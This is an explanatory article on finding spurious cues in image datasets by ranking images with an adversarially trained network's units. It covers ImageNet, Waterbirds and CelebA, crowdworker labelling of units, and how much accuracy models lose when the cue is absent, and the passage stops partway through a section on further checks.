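# Finding spurious cues in image datasets by ranking the images

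## What is a spurious cue, and why sort a dataset by it?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns the classes from labelled examples. Most training photographs labelled "otter" also show water, so water predicts the label fairly well, and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from relying on it. A network that relies on water may misclassify an otter lying on a rock.

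In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to find such cases. They sort the images of each class by how strongly the things that usually accompany the object appear, which they call spuriosity, and look at both ends of the list. The high-ranked otters swim in rippling water, while the low-ranked ones sit on land. The top-ranked images of rhinoceros beetles show them on human hands, and those of lighters show flames in the dark.

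### Core cues and spurious cues

A core cue is a visual pattern that is part of the class object, such as an otter's fur. A spurious cue is a visual pattern that often accompanies the object but is not part of it, such as the water around the otter. The distinction comes from Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, who needed a wording that paid online workers could apply to thousands of pictures. They first told workers that a cue is spurious if removing it would not change the label, but workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable with its legs out of view. Singla and Feizi then asked whether the pattern belongs to the definition of the object, which makes limbs core. A core cue is therefore part of the object but may not be needed to recognise it.

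Singla and Feizi also give a formal version. Write L for the label, C for the core cues and S for the spurious ones. Then S and L are independent once C is known:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Someone who has a full view of the animal learns nothing more about whether it is an otter by looking at the water. But when the animal is small, blurred or half hidden, C is only partly known and the water becomes informative, which is one reason a network might learn to rely on it. Singla and Feizi themselves call the formal definition incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors in real scenes.

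Whether a cue is core or spurious depends on the class. Wang and colleagues show a network unit that responds to flowers, which are core for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Water is likewise spurious for otters and core for a lakeshore. Of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found in ImageNet, 63.8% were core for some other class. Each class therefore needs its own list of spurious cues, whereas benchmarks with a single fixed spurious attribute in effect use one list for the whole dataset.

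Wang and colleagues found spurious cues in 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They had workers judge the five most important patterns for each class, including 232 classes that Singla and Feizi had already covered, and 630 of the 5,000 patterns were judged spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives the same totals and adds that in 15 classes all five patterns were spurious; "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" were early examples. The true number of spurious cues is probably higher, because the search covered only five patterns per class, and Singla and Feizi found more spurious patterns at the fourth and fifth places than at the top. The individual judgements are also rough. One pattern for the Alpine ibex was judged spurious because three workers thought the highlighted region was the mountain behind the animal, while two thought it was the ibex.

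### How a network turns features into a class

The last layer of a classifier before its output consists of units that researchers call neural features. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. Each unit produces a number for an image, and in favourable cases that number rises when a recognisable pattern is present, such as fur or flowers. The network then computes a raw score for every class, the logit, as a weighted sum of these numbers:

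logit of class c = w(c,1) · r(1) + w(c,2) · r(2) + … + w(c,2048) · r(2048)

Here r(i) is the activation of unit i on the image, and w(c,i) is the weight connecting unit i to class c. Most networks also add a constant for each class. The network then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so it predicts the class with the largest logit.

An invented example shows how water in a picture can affect the predicted label. Suppose the otter class gives weight 1 to a fur unit and weight 0.8 to a water unit. An otter in a lake activates both units at 3, so its otter logit is 5.4. An otter on a rock activates only the fur unit, so its otter logit is 3. If the marmot logit is 4 for both pictures, the network labels the lake picture correctly but labels the rock picture "marmot". This can happen because the sum treats the water unit as evidence for an otter in the same way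 as the fur unit, although water is part of the scenery.

The model learns the weights from the training images. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* points out that a model trained in the standard way will associate a pattern with a class only if enough images of that class contain it. Water easily meets this condition for the otter class because many otter images show it.

### Why a good test score can hide the problem

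*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to label pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When shape and position were no longer linked, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

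No test on pictures of the original kind could have revealed this, because shape, position and the number of white pixels each solve the task there, the moons being smaller than the stars. Similarly, a network that recognises cows in photographs by the grass under them scores well as long as the test cows also stand on grass, but fails when a cow stands on a beach.

Several research communities have described this failure under different names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that each community mostly cites its own papers. "Simplicity bias" means that networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to fit over harder ones. "Clever Hans" is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender observe that validation and test images often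 contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

Most datasets contain a few images that would expose the shortcut. These show a class without its usual spurious cue, such as otters on land or cows on the beach. They form a minority subpopulation, too small to have much effect on an average over the dataset.

### ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA

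Most of the evidence on rankings comes from three datasets, which differ in how much anyone knows in advance about their spurious cues.

ImageNet is the largest of them and the least controlled. The version in general use has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each class also has 50 validation images and 100 test images. The organisers searched for class names in several languages on image search engines, then asked online workers to confirm that the object was in each picture. This check filters out photographs without an otter, but it leaves otters and water together in the data, along with anything else people tend to photograph together.

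Researchers normally report ImageNet accuracy on the validation set because the organisers never released the test labels (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). The organisers collected the 50 validation images per class by nearly the same procedure as the training images, so the two sets share most of their correlations, but not all. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires, while the training images show a much wider range. They also estimate that 15 to 21% of validation images contain objects from more than one ImageNet class. In such an image, the object that counts as a spurious cue under the official label would be a correct answer under another label.

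The Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, has a deliberate spurious cue, the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that researchers can measure accuracy on the rare combinations.

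CelebA consists of real photographs with attributes that people might treat as cues. *A degree of image identification at sub-human scales could be possible* (2023) reports that it contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Sagawa and colleagues used it for a task of classifying hair as blond or dark, in which hair is the core cue and the person's gender is the spurious one. Their training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Wang and colleagues classify hair as blond or brown instead.

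Because the groups were known, Sagawa and colleagues could measure the failures that average accuracy hides. They trained ResNet-50 networks in the standard way and compared average test accuracy with test accuracy on the worst group. The figures were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because it was at least 99.9% even on the worst group.

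Much of the contrast arises because waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2% of the training images. If test images came in the same proportions, a network could misclassify every one of these birds and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training proportions. Equal weights would have given a lower average.

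### What sorting adds to heatmaps and new test sets

ImageNet has no labels for backgrounds or accompanying objects, so nobody can look up the worst group. One can instead inspect the model's decisions one at a time with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image to which a network or one of its units responds, but a single heatmap is often ambiguous. Singla and Feizi show one that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. They had to alter the image to strengthen the unit's response, which amplified the wires, to show that the unit had nothing to do with the cougar. A heatmap for one image also doesn't show how many other images in the class contain wires. Ranking the images helps with both problems, because the pattern shared by the top-ranked images stands out and the bottom-ranked images show the class without it.

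Researchers have also collected new test sets that show objects in odd poses or unfamiliar rooms. These can expose a shortcut, but someone must first guess which one to look for and then find or stage the photographs. Adding more data of the old kind does not help much, because the new photographs will also show otters swimming. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcut opportunities persist in very large datasets.

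Sorting uses existing images. With about 1,300 training images in a class, even a rare situation has a fair chance of appearing a few times, and the ranking groups those images together as natural counterexamples. The validation set has only fifty images per class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between top- and bottom-ranked images is easier to see in the training set, though they find that it also appears in the validation set. The ten lowest-ranked validation images are a fifth of the class's validation images, so some of them may well still show a bit of the cue.

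### A cue in the image and a cue in use

The phrase "reliance on non-core features" conflates the fact that a photograph contains water with the fact that a given model's answer depends on the water. Each needs its own evidence. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between the shortcut opportunities in a dataset and how a model combines features into a decision rule. From here on, "reliance" always means a model's dependence on a feature.

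Most rankings score how strongly a cue is present in each image. To test whether a model relies on the cue, researchers usually compare its accuracy on high-ranked and low-ranked images and take a drop as a sign that it does. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong. Otters on land may also be further from the camera or lie in unusual poses, in which case some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to water. The comparison can also miss real reliance, because accuracy changes only when the cue changes which class scores highest. In the invented example above, if the marmot had scored 2 instead of 4, the otter on the rock would have kept its correct label even though water was adding 2.4 to the logit of every swimming otter.

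A more direct test is to alter only the cue. Singla and Feizi added mild random noise to regions of images of drakes, a class on which a standard ResNet-50 reached 95.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise was on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was on core regions, such as the bird's head. Regions differ in size and so receive different amounts of noise, but the general pattern held when Singla and Feizi compared disturbances of similar strength, which is strong evidence that this network relies on spurious cues to recognize drakes.

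Wang and colleagues nonetheless moved away from the method. Noisy patches make images unlike anything in the training data, and the results change with the amount of noise. Some newer models were also trained with noise and tolerate it better, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Using sorted natural photographs avoids these problems but leaves the other differences between swimming and resting otters uncontrolled.

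Even the presence score depends partly on reliance. Wang and colleagues compute it from the units that contribute most to a class's logit in one adversarially trained network. Such a network is trained on images altered to fool it, which tends to make its units easier for people to interpret. If this network does not rely on a cue, the score leaves that cue out, even if another model relies on it heavily.

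## How can a trained network score images for spurious cues?

Ranking the images in a class requires a score for how strong the spurious cues are in each one. Having people score all 1.28 million training images would be slow and expensive. Singla and Feizi instead used the units of a trained network to score the images, and asked people only to judge what each unit responds to, from five pictures per unit.

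Overlapping groups of researchers at the University of Maryland developed the method over several papers. Singla and Feizi covered 232 ImageNet classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the work to all 1,000. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi then ranked the images of 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, a collection they called Hard ImageNet. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a general ranking method and used it to compare 89 models.

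### The network used as an instrument

Every score comes from one adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training alters each image slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Singla and Feizi used a network trained with alterations of Euclidean length at most 3. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an alteration of length 3, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than 0.01, which is hard to see.

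A standard network can use patterns that help predict the label even if they are too faint for people to notice. Adversarial training makes these faint patterns unreliable, because a small alteration can erase or fake them, and the patterns that remain useful tend to be ones people can recognise. In support, Singla and Feizi cite earlier work on altering an image to raise one unit's activation. With a standard network the changes are often imperceptible, but with an adversarially trained network they form visible patterns.

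Adversarial training lowers accuracy. On the Salient ImageNet test images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same limit of 3 classified 82.0% correctly, compared with 92.2% for a standard one. Lower accuracy matters less when the network is only a tool for scoring images, since researchers usually want to examine other models. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* also found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to noise outside the core regions, relative to noise on them. That would be a defect in a classifier, but it may help with scoring images, because a network that relies more on scenery probably has more units that respond to it.

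### Choosing five units per class

With 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, there are more than two million pairs of a class and a unit, far too many for people to inspect. Singla and Feizi therefore keep only the five units that contribute most to each class's logit. They take the training images that the network assigns to the class, average each unit's activation over them, and multiply by the weight that connects the unit to the class:

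importance of unit i for class c = w(c,i) · (mean of r(i) over images assigned to c)

Suppose a fur unit has weight 1 and a mean activation of 3 on the images assigned to "otter", while a water unit has weight 0.8 and a mean of 2.5. Their importances are 3 and 2. A third unit, which responds to bright pictures, has a mean of 10 but a weight of only 0.05, so its importance is 0.5 and it would probably miss the top five.

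Because the formula uses a mean, it gives higher scores to cues that appear in many images. A unit with an activation of 6 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of only 0.6. This suits the purpose, since a spurious cue is by definition one that often appears with the object. The formula also leaves out cues that lower a class's score, because activations in this layer of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so a unit with a negative weight cannot have a positive importance.

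An earlier method called Barlow, which Singla developed with other colleagues, looked for units whose activations best predicted the network's mistakes. If nearly all the otters in the training images are swimming and the network classifies them correctly because of the water, there are few mistakes, and Barlow misses the unit that responds to water. Ranking units by their contribution to the logit doesn't depend on mistakes.

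### What the crowdworkers saw

For each pair, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw two panels. One described the class, with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three validation images. The other showed the five images that most activated the unit, out of those the network assigned to the class, with two kinds of visual aid below them.

The first of the aids was a heatmap. Just before its last layer, the network has a coarse grid of responses for each unit, with one value for each part of the image, and the unit's activation is the average over this grid. To make the heatmap, Singla and Feizi rescaled the grid to run from 0 to 1, stretched it to the size of the image and overlaid it in colour.

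The second was a feature attack, the technique that had separated the cougar from the wires in front of it. It changes the image in 25 steps, each chosen to raise the unit's activation, so that whatever the unit responds to becomes exaggerated. Workers made little use of it. In the reasons they gave during the first study, "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, appeared more than 1,200 times, while "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, appeared only 29 times. Feature attacks are meant to show which of two things a unit responds to when a heatmap covers both, so workers may have left some of those cases unresolved.

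Workers then chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The instructions gave examples, such as a cougar's nose (part of the object) and the baby in a bassinet (a separate object). Five workers judged each pair. The unit counted as spurious for that class if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", in any combination, and as core otherwise.

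The first study found 160 spurious pairs among 1,160, and the second found 468 among the remaining 3,840. The sum is 628, and the published total is 630, a difference too small to matter. At ten cents each, the 25,000 answers would have cost about $2,500, which is little for a dataset of this size. Workers earned about $8 an hour on average, which implies about 45 seconds per answer.

### How thin a label can be

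All five workers agreed that one unit for the class "barn spider" responded to the spider's legs. For the Alpine ibex unit described earlier, three workers chose the mountain and two chose the animal. Both units were labeled by the same rule, and the totals count the two labels equally. If one of the three had chosen the animal instead, the ibex unit would have been labeled core and dropped from the ranking. When a unit with such a close vote is the only spurious one in its class, one worker's answer determines whether the class has a ranking.

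Labelling a unit wrongly biases the ranking as well as adding noise. If the ibex unit actually responds to the animal, it activates most on pictures where the ibex is prominent, and including it moves those pictures towards the top of a list that is supposed to show mountains. Part of any accuracy difference between the top and bottom of the list would then reflect how clearly the ibex is visible. One possible check is to look at the images in other classes that activate the unit most. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* shows a unit that is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski but core for mountains, valley and volcano. That unit is unlikely to be an ibex detector, because it responds strongly to volcanoes.

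Errors of this kind affect the spurious list more than the core list, because most patterns are core, and mislabeling even a small share of them adds many false entries to the spurious list. If each worker independently misjudges one pattern in ten, a majority of five is wrong for fewer than 1% of pairs, and about 38 of the 630 spurious labels would be false. If each worker misjudges one in five, the majority is wrong for about 6% of pairs, and about 267 of the spurious labels would be false.

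The calculation is only a guide, because workers' errors are not independent. Ambiguous pictures mislead several workers at once, while clear ones mislead almost nobody. The second study had only 137 workers, who judged 140 pairs each on average, so one person's habits could affect many labels. The vote counts for each pair would therefore be more informative than the majority label. Later methods replace the workers with language models, which removes the cost of paying them, but ambiguous cases still have to be decided.

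### From activations to a score

Once the spurious units of a class are known, scoring an image needs no further human work. Let S(c) be the set of spurious units for class c, and let μ(i,c) and σ(i,c) be the mean and standard deviation of unit i's activation over the images of that class. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues define the spuriosity of an image x as the average of its standardised activations:

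spuriosity of x = (1 / |S(c)|) · Σ [r(i) − μ(i,c)] / σ(i,c), summed over the units i in S(c)

Here |S(c)| is the number of spurious units, and r(i) is the activation of unit i on x.

Take a class with two spurious units. On one image, the first has an activation of 3.0, where the class mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. The second has an activation of 0.8, with a class mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardised values are

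(3.0 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 3.0

(0.8 − 1.0) / 0.4 = −0.5

and the image's spuriosity is (3.0 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. The first cue is much stronger than usual for the class and the second slightly weaker, so the image ranks fairly high.

Standardising puts the units on a common scale. Without it, a unit whose activations range from 0 to 10 would outweigh one whose activations range from 0 to 1. It also makes the score relative to the class. An otter picture with a score of 0 has the usual amount of water for an otter picture, which may be a lot. An otter picture and a lighter picture that both score 1 may therefore contain cues of different strength. When a class has only one spurious unit, standardising doesn't affect the ranking, which is the order of that unit's activations.

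The average is harder to interpret when a class has two unrelated cues. For example, otter pictures might often show water and, independently, a zoo fence. An otter in an open lake might score +2 for water and −2 for the fence, while an otter on dry ground behind a fence might score −2 for water and +2 for the fence. Both pictures have a spuriosity of 0, as does a picture with average amounts of each cue. A network that relies on water and ignores fences may classify the first picture correctly and the second incorrectly, but the ranking puts them side by side in the middle.

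The bottom of the list is affected too, because an image must lack both cues to get there. If each cue is independently missing from 10% of the images, only 1% lack both, or about 13 in a class of 1,300. About 117 more show the fence without the water. These are useful counterexamples for a network that relies on water, but many will rank too high to be included in a comparison of the top and bottom of the list.

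Units that respond to the same cue also distort the score. If two of three spurious units respond to water and the third to fences, water makes up two thirds of the score, even if no model relies on it more than on fences. Ranking the images by each unit separately avoids both problems but produces several lists per class. Neural PCA, the technique used in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), likewise scores images along one direction of variation at a time.

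### What the second round of checks covered

Workers had judged each unit from the five images that activated it most, so their judgement might not hold for images with lower activations. Singla and Feizi checked this for their 160 spurious pairs. For each pair, they took the 65 most strongly activating training images from the class, and workers compared heatmaps from the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 pairs, a majority said that the two sets of heatmaps showed the same thing.

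*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports a broader check of all 5,000 pairs, using the 260 images with the highest activations for each pair, about 20% of a typical class. For each pair, workers saw fifteen of these images, including the five with the weakest activations, in three groups of five. They marked any heatmap that looked different from most others in its group, then said whether the three groups showed the same attribute. 4,763 pairs passed. It is unclear how strict the test was, because the main text says a pass required a majority of the five workers, while an appendix says it required at least four.

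The overall pass rate of 95.3% mostly reflects the core units, of which 96.5% passed. Only 547 of the 630 spurious units (86.8%) passed. This lower rate is the relevant one for ranking by spurious cues, and it means about one spurious unit in eight didn't consistently show the same thing even in the top fifth of its class.

No worker in this study saw an image from the lower four fifths of the ranking, so the result supports the claim that high-ranked otters share the same cue, but not that low-ranked otters lack it. The second claim is just as important because low-ranked images are supposed to be the minority subpopulation. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues show convincing examples from the bottom of many lists, but these examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

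The heatmaps are especially doubtful there. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website offers 6,405,835 masks, which are heatmaps that programs can use to select regions. Each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images has one mask for each of its class's five units, whether or not the pattern is present. The study covered about 1.3 million of these masks, and Moayeri, Wang and colleagues warn that the others "may not be perfectly reliable". This may be because rescaling each grid to run from 0 to 1 gives even a very weak response a bright spot, so the water mask for an otter on a rock will still highlight part of the image.

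The ranking uses activations and avoids this problem, but a low activation can mean that the cue is small rather than absent. Since an activation is an average over the grid, water that covers half as many cells produces roughly half the activation. A close-up of a swimming otter's head may therefore rank below a distant otter beside a lake. In Hard ImageNet, Moayeri and colleagues observed that objects were smaller and less centred than in a comparison dataset in which models relied less on spurious cues. If the same tendency holds within a class, the ranking partly sorts images from distant views to close-ups. Close-ups are often easier to classify, which would make the drop in accuracy at the bottom of the ranking look smaller than it is. Workers could check how many of the fifty lowest-ranked otter images contain visible water.

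### Whether one network's units matter to other models

A dependable water unit is of limited interest unless models other than the adversarially trained network also rely on water, and the noise experiments give some evidence that they do. Singla and Feizi used the units to locate regions, then added noise to those regions and tested a standard ResNet-50, which had played no part in labelling the units. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

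The size of the effect depends on the model. Adding noise to the region of one spurious unit for the class "bee" lowered accuracy by 40.0 points for a standard ResNet-50, but by only 3.1 for ViT-B/32, a newer transformer network. For the loggerhead turtle, the losses were 73.8 and 30.8 points. Some of the difference may come from how well each model tolerates noise in general. A score from one network is therefore a reasonable guide to which cues are worth testing in another, but it gives little information about how much the second network relies on them.

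The activations also help explain the network's mistakes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* compared the images that the adversarially trained network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 of the 324 classes that had both core and spurious units, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations. In one such case, the network labelled a fireboat "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. The opposite pattern appeared in 17 classes, where spurious cues seem to have helped. For example, a burning match is still recognisable by its flame when most of the stick is outside the frame.

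None of this shows that a cue alone can make the network predict the class when the object is absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* raises this objection to the noise experiments and calls a cue "harmful" only if it can do this.

### A cheaper version for other datasets

ImageNet already had a suitable network. For other datasets, Singla and Feizi recommended adversarially training a new one, which takes much more computation than standard training because the procedure must compute a new alteration for every image on every pass. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues instead keep the adversarially trained ImageNet network, freeze its features and fit only a new linear layer for the new classes. They use this method, called last-layer retraining, only to find cues, whereas other researchers use it to make a model less biased.

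The new layer supplies the weights w(c,i) for the new classes, and the rest of the method stays the same. A task with two classes needs only 4,096 weights and perhaps two constants, whereas a full ResNet-50 has more than 20 million parameters. Such a task also yields ten class-unit pairs, few enough for one person to inspect.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues tried this on three datasets. Waterbirds serves as a check, because Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately correlated bird type with background, and the procedure recovered that cue. In hair-colour classification on CelebA, it flagged skin colour. In UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race, it found units for a suit and tie, for the colour pink and for glasses.

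Singla and Feizi expected their method to struggle with signals such as gender or race, which have no particular location for a heatmap to highlight. The CelebA result partly eases this concern. Skin colour and neckties do have locations, so the method can pick up visible signs that go with such attributes. It may still miss gender itself, the cue that Sagawa and colleagues studied in CelebA, if the evidence is spread across the whole face.

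The shortcut is more reliable when the frozen features suit the new task. The new layers reached accuracies between 77.6% and 95.3%, except for one that classified faces by race, which reached 66.7%. When accuracy is low, the units with the largest contributions may be a poor guide to what a better classifier would use.

The frozen network can also reveal only patterns for which it already has units. Suits, ties and sunglasses are ImageNet classes, so it is unsurprising that the network has units for them. Medical images are harder. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* cites a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to identify hospitals from cues such as a metal token on the scan. A network trained on ImageNet is unlikely to have a unit for that token, so for such a dataset it is probably safer to train a new network, though this takes more computation.

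## How much accuracy do models lose when the cue is missing?

Wang and colleagues measure how much accuracy models lose without the cue by computing the spurious gap, which is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked ones. If a model correctly labels nine of the ten otter images with the most water and six of the ten with the least, its spurious gap for otters is 30 percentage points.

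Averaged over the 357 classes with at least one known spurious cue, all 89 models tested were less accurate on the low-ranked images than on the high-ranked ones, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models included ResNets and other convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks that learned their features without labels, adversarially trained ResNets, and several versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

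Chance cannot plausibly explain this loss, because each model's average covers 3,570 images at each end of the rankings, which gives a sampling error of about one point. The two groups of images do differ in difficulty, but the missing cue may not account for the whole loss.

### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

The raw gap is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on general accuracy as well as on reliance on the cue. For example, a perfect model and one that guesses at random both have no gap.

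Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, met the same problem when they compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on newly collected test sets. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new test but loses 14 points instead of 5. They therefore fitted a trend β through ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one, and counted only the excess over the prediction. They called this excess effective robustness. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the two ends of the ranking:

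effective robustness = accuracy on low-ranked images − β(accuracy on high-ranked images)

Here β is a straight line fitted to the models' results. If a model has 85% accuracy on high-ranked images and the line predicts 65% on low-ranked ones, but the model reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 5 points.

Most of the 89 models lay close to the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had found similarly close relationships on many other pairs of test sets, across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

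Zero-shot CLIP, which compares an image with the written class names and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was well above the line. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness. The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* reverses this order and calls CLIP the most biased, but the results and the appendix agree on the order given here. The other groups of models differed little.

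The adversarially trained models may have placed low partly because one such network was used to score the images. The test uses low-ranked images, which activate that network's spurious units only weakly, so the network has less evidence for the right answer. Another model's units may respond more strongly to the same images, but other adversarially trained networks probably have similar units.

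### Why adversarial training increases reliance

Evidence from outside the rankings supports the result for adversarially trained models. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, first analysed a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of features. An adversary that can alter the features by a Euclidean length of at most ε can change the output by up to ε · ‖θ‖, where θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

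In a hypothetical example, a fur feature and a water feature both equal 1 in a typical otter picture. A model that uses only fur has weights (1, 0), so ‖θ‖ is 1. A model that uses both equally has weights (0.5, 0.5), so ‖θ‖ is about 0.71. Both models output 1 for the picture, but the adversary can move the second model's output only 71% as far. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses water, even if water is a less reliable sign of an otter than fur.

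For normally distributed data, Moayeri and colleagues express the trade-off exactly. If σ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction error without an attack, the loss under attack is

(1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε · ‖θ‖)²

When ε = 0, this reduces to σ², and the best model uses only the core features. As ε grows, spreading small weights over many features helps more, and the loss in ordinary accuracy matters less.

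Another common form of adversarial training limits the change to each feature separately. The relevant quantity is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models in the example, so using the water feature has no advantage. It has an advantage again if the water feature varies over a larger range than the fur feature, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect.

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with a Euclidean limit on the perturbations and ten with another kind of limit. One test used ImageNet-9, whose images show objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The test measured how much accuracy drops when the background comes from a random picture instead of another picture of the same class. Nine of the ten networks with a Euclidean limit had a larger drop than standard networks, as did five of the other ten. A ResNet-50 trained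 with a Euclidean limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten networks with a Euclidean limit and six of the others had larger gaps than the standard networks.

Neither test uses rankings, so the choice of scoring network can't explain these results. The networks also learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the standard networks, so here the training method changed how much a model relies on backgrounds.

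### Does the data matter more than the method?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it learns. They base this mainly on two figures. When they averaged each class's gap over all models, the variance across classes was 3.1 times the variance across models. The correlation between two models' gaps on the 357 classes averaged r = 0.69 over all pairs of models, so a class with a large gap for one model tends to have a large gap for others. They also cite this agreement as a reason for scoring images with a single network.

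The study's models varied widely in architecture and training procedure, but nearly all had learned from ImageNet, so the study was not set up to compare the effect of the data with that of the method. Comparing classes, such as otters and lighters, does not isolate the effect of the data either, because classes differ in much besides their spurious cues. For example, some have close lookalikes among the other 999 classes, and some have many wrong labels.

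The small number of images per class is a further problem. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.8 on a class's high-ranked images and 0.6 on its low-ranked ones. With ten images at each end, the standard error of the 20-point gap is

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 10 + 0.6 · 0.4 / 10) = √0.04 = 0.20

or 20 points, as large as the gap itself. A single class's gap could easily be 0 or 40 by chance.

Averaging over 89 models doesn't remove this error, because they are all tested on the same twenty images. If two of the ten low-ranked otter images are blurred beyond recognition, nearly every model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on the low-ranked images. The class then appears to have a large gap across models, which can look like a shared bias.

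*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different models, including CLIP and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Of the validation images, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that at most one model got them wrong, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at most one got them right. People shown a trivial and an impossible image side by side could tell which was which 81.4% of the time. Label errors explained only a small part of the pattern.

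In a more controlled comparison, Meding and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a small ResNet, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the order of the data. They measured agreement between models using "error consistency", which is 0 when two models share no more errors than expected by chance and 1 when their errors coincide. Error consistency was about 0.7 regardless of what they changed.

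That number allows a rough calculation, which neither group of researchers makes. For two models of equal accuracy, error consistency equals the correlation between their right and wrong answers. The calculation assumes that all 357 classes have the same true gap and that the measured gaps differ only because of which twenty photographs each class happens to have. If any two models' answers to the same photograph correlated at 0.7, their class gaps would also correlate at 0.7, very close to the 0.69 that Wang and colleagues observed. Averaging over many models would then reduce the standard error in the example only from 20 points to about 17.

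This is an extreme case rather than an estimate. The 89 models were more varied than those behind the figure of 0.7 and probably agreed less. Part of their agreement also comes from whole classes being easy or hard, and subtracting accuracy at one end of a class from accuracy at the other largely cancels that part. Real differences between classes surely exist as well. The calculation still shows that a correlation of 0.69 is weak evidence of shared spurious cues, because shared image difficulty could produce much of it.

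The variance ratio has the same weakness. Each model's average gap is calculated from 7,140 images, but each class's from only 20. Sampling error therefore adds a lot to the variation across classes and almost nothing to the variation across models, which would raise the ratio even if the classes did not differ.

Testing two models on separate images would help resolve the question. Researchers could compute one model's class gaps on the odd-ranked images from each end of the list and the other's on the even-ranked images. Any remaining correlation between the gaps would reflect the class rather than particular photographs, although with only five images at each end, random variation would weaken it.

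### Two further checks by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues also compared how two models respond to damaged images. For each of the 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit, they took the 65 images that activate the unit most. They then altered only the region the unit responds to, in three ways: greying it out to remove colour, blurring it to remove texture, and cutting it into patches and rotating each one to break up shape. For spurious units, they left any overlapping core region untouched.

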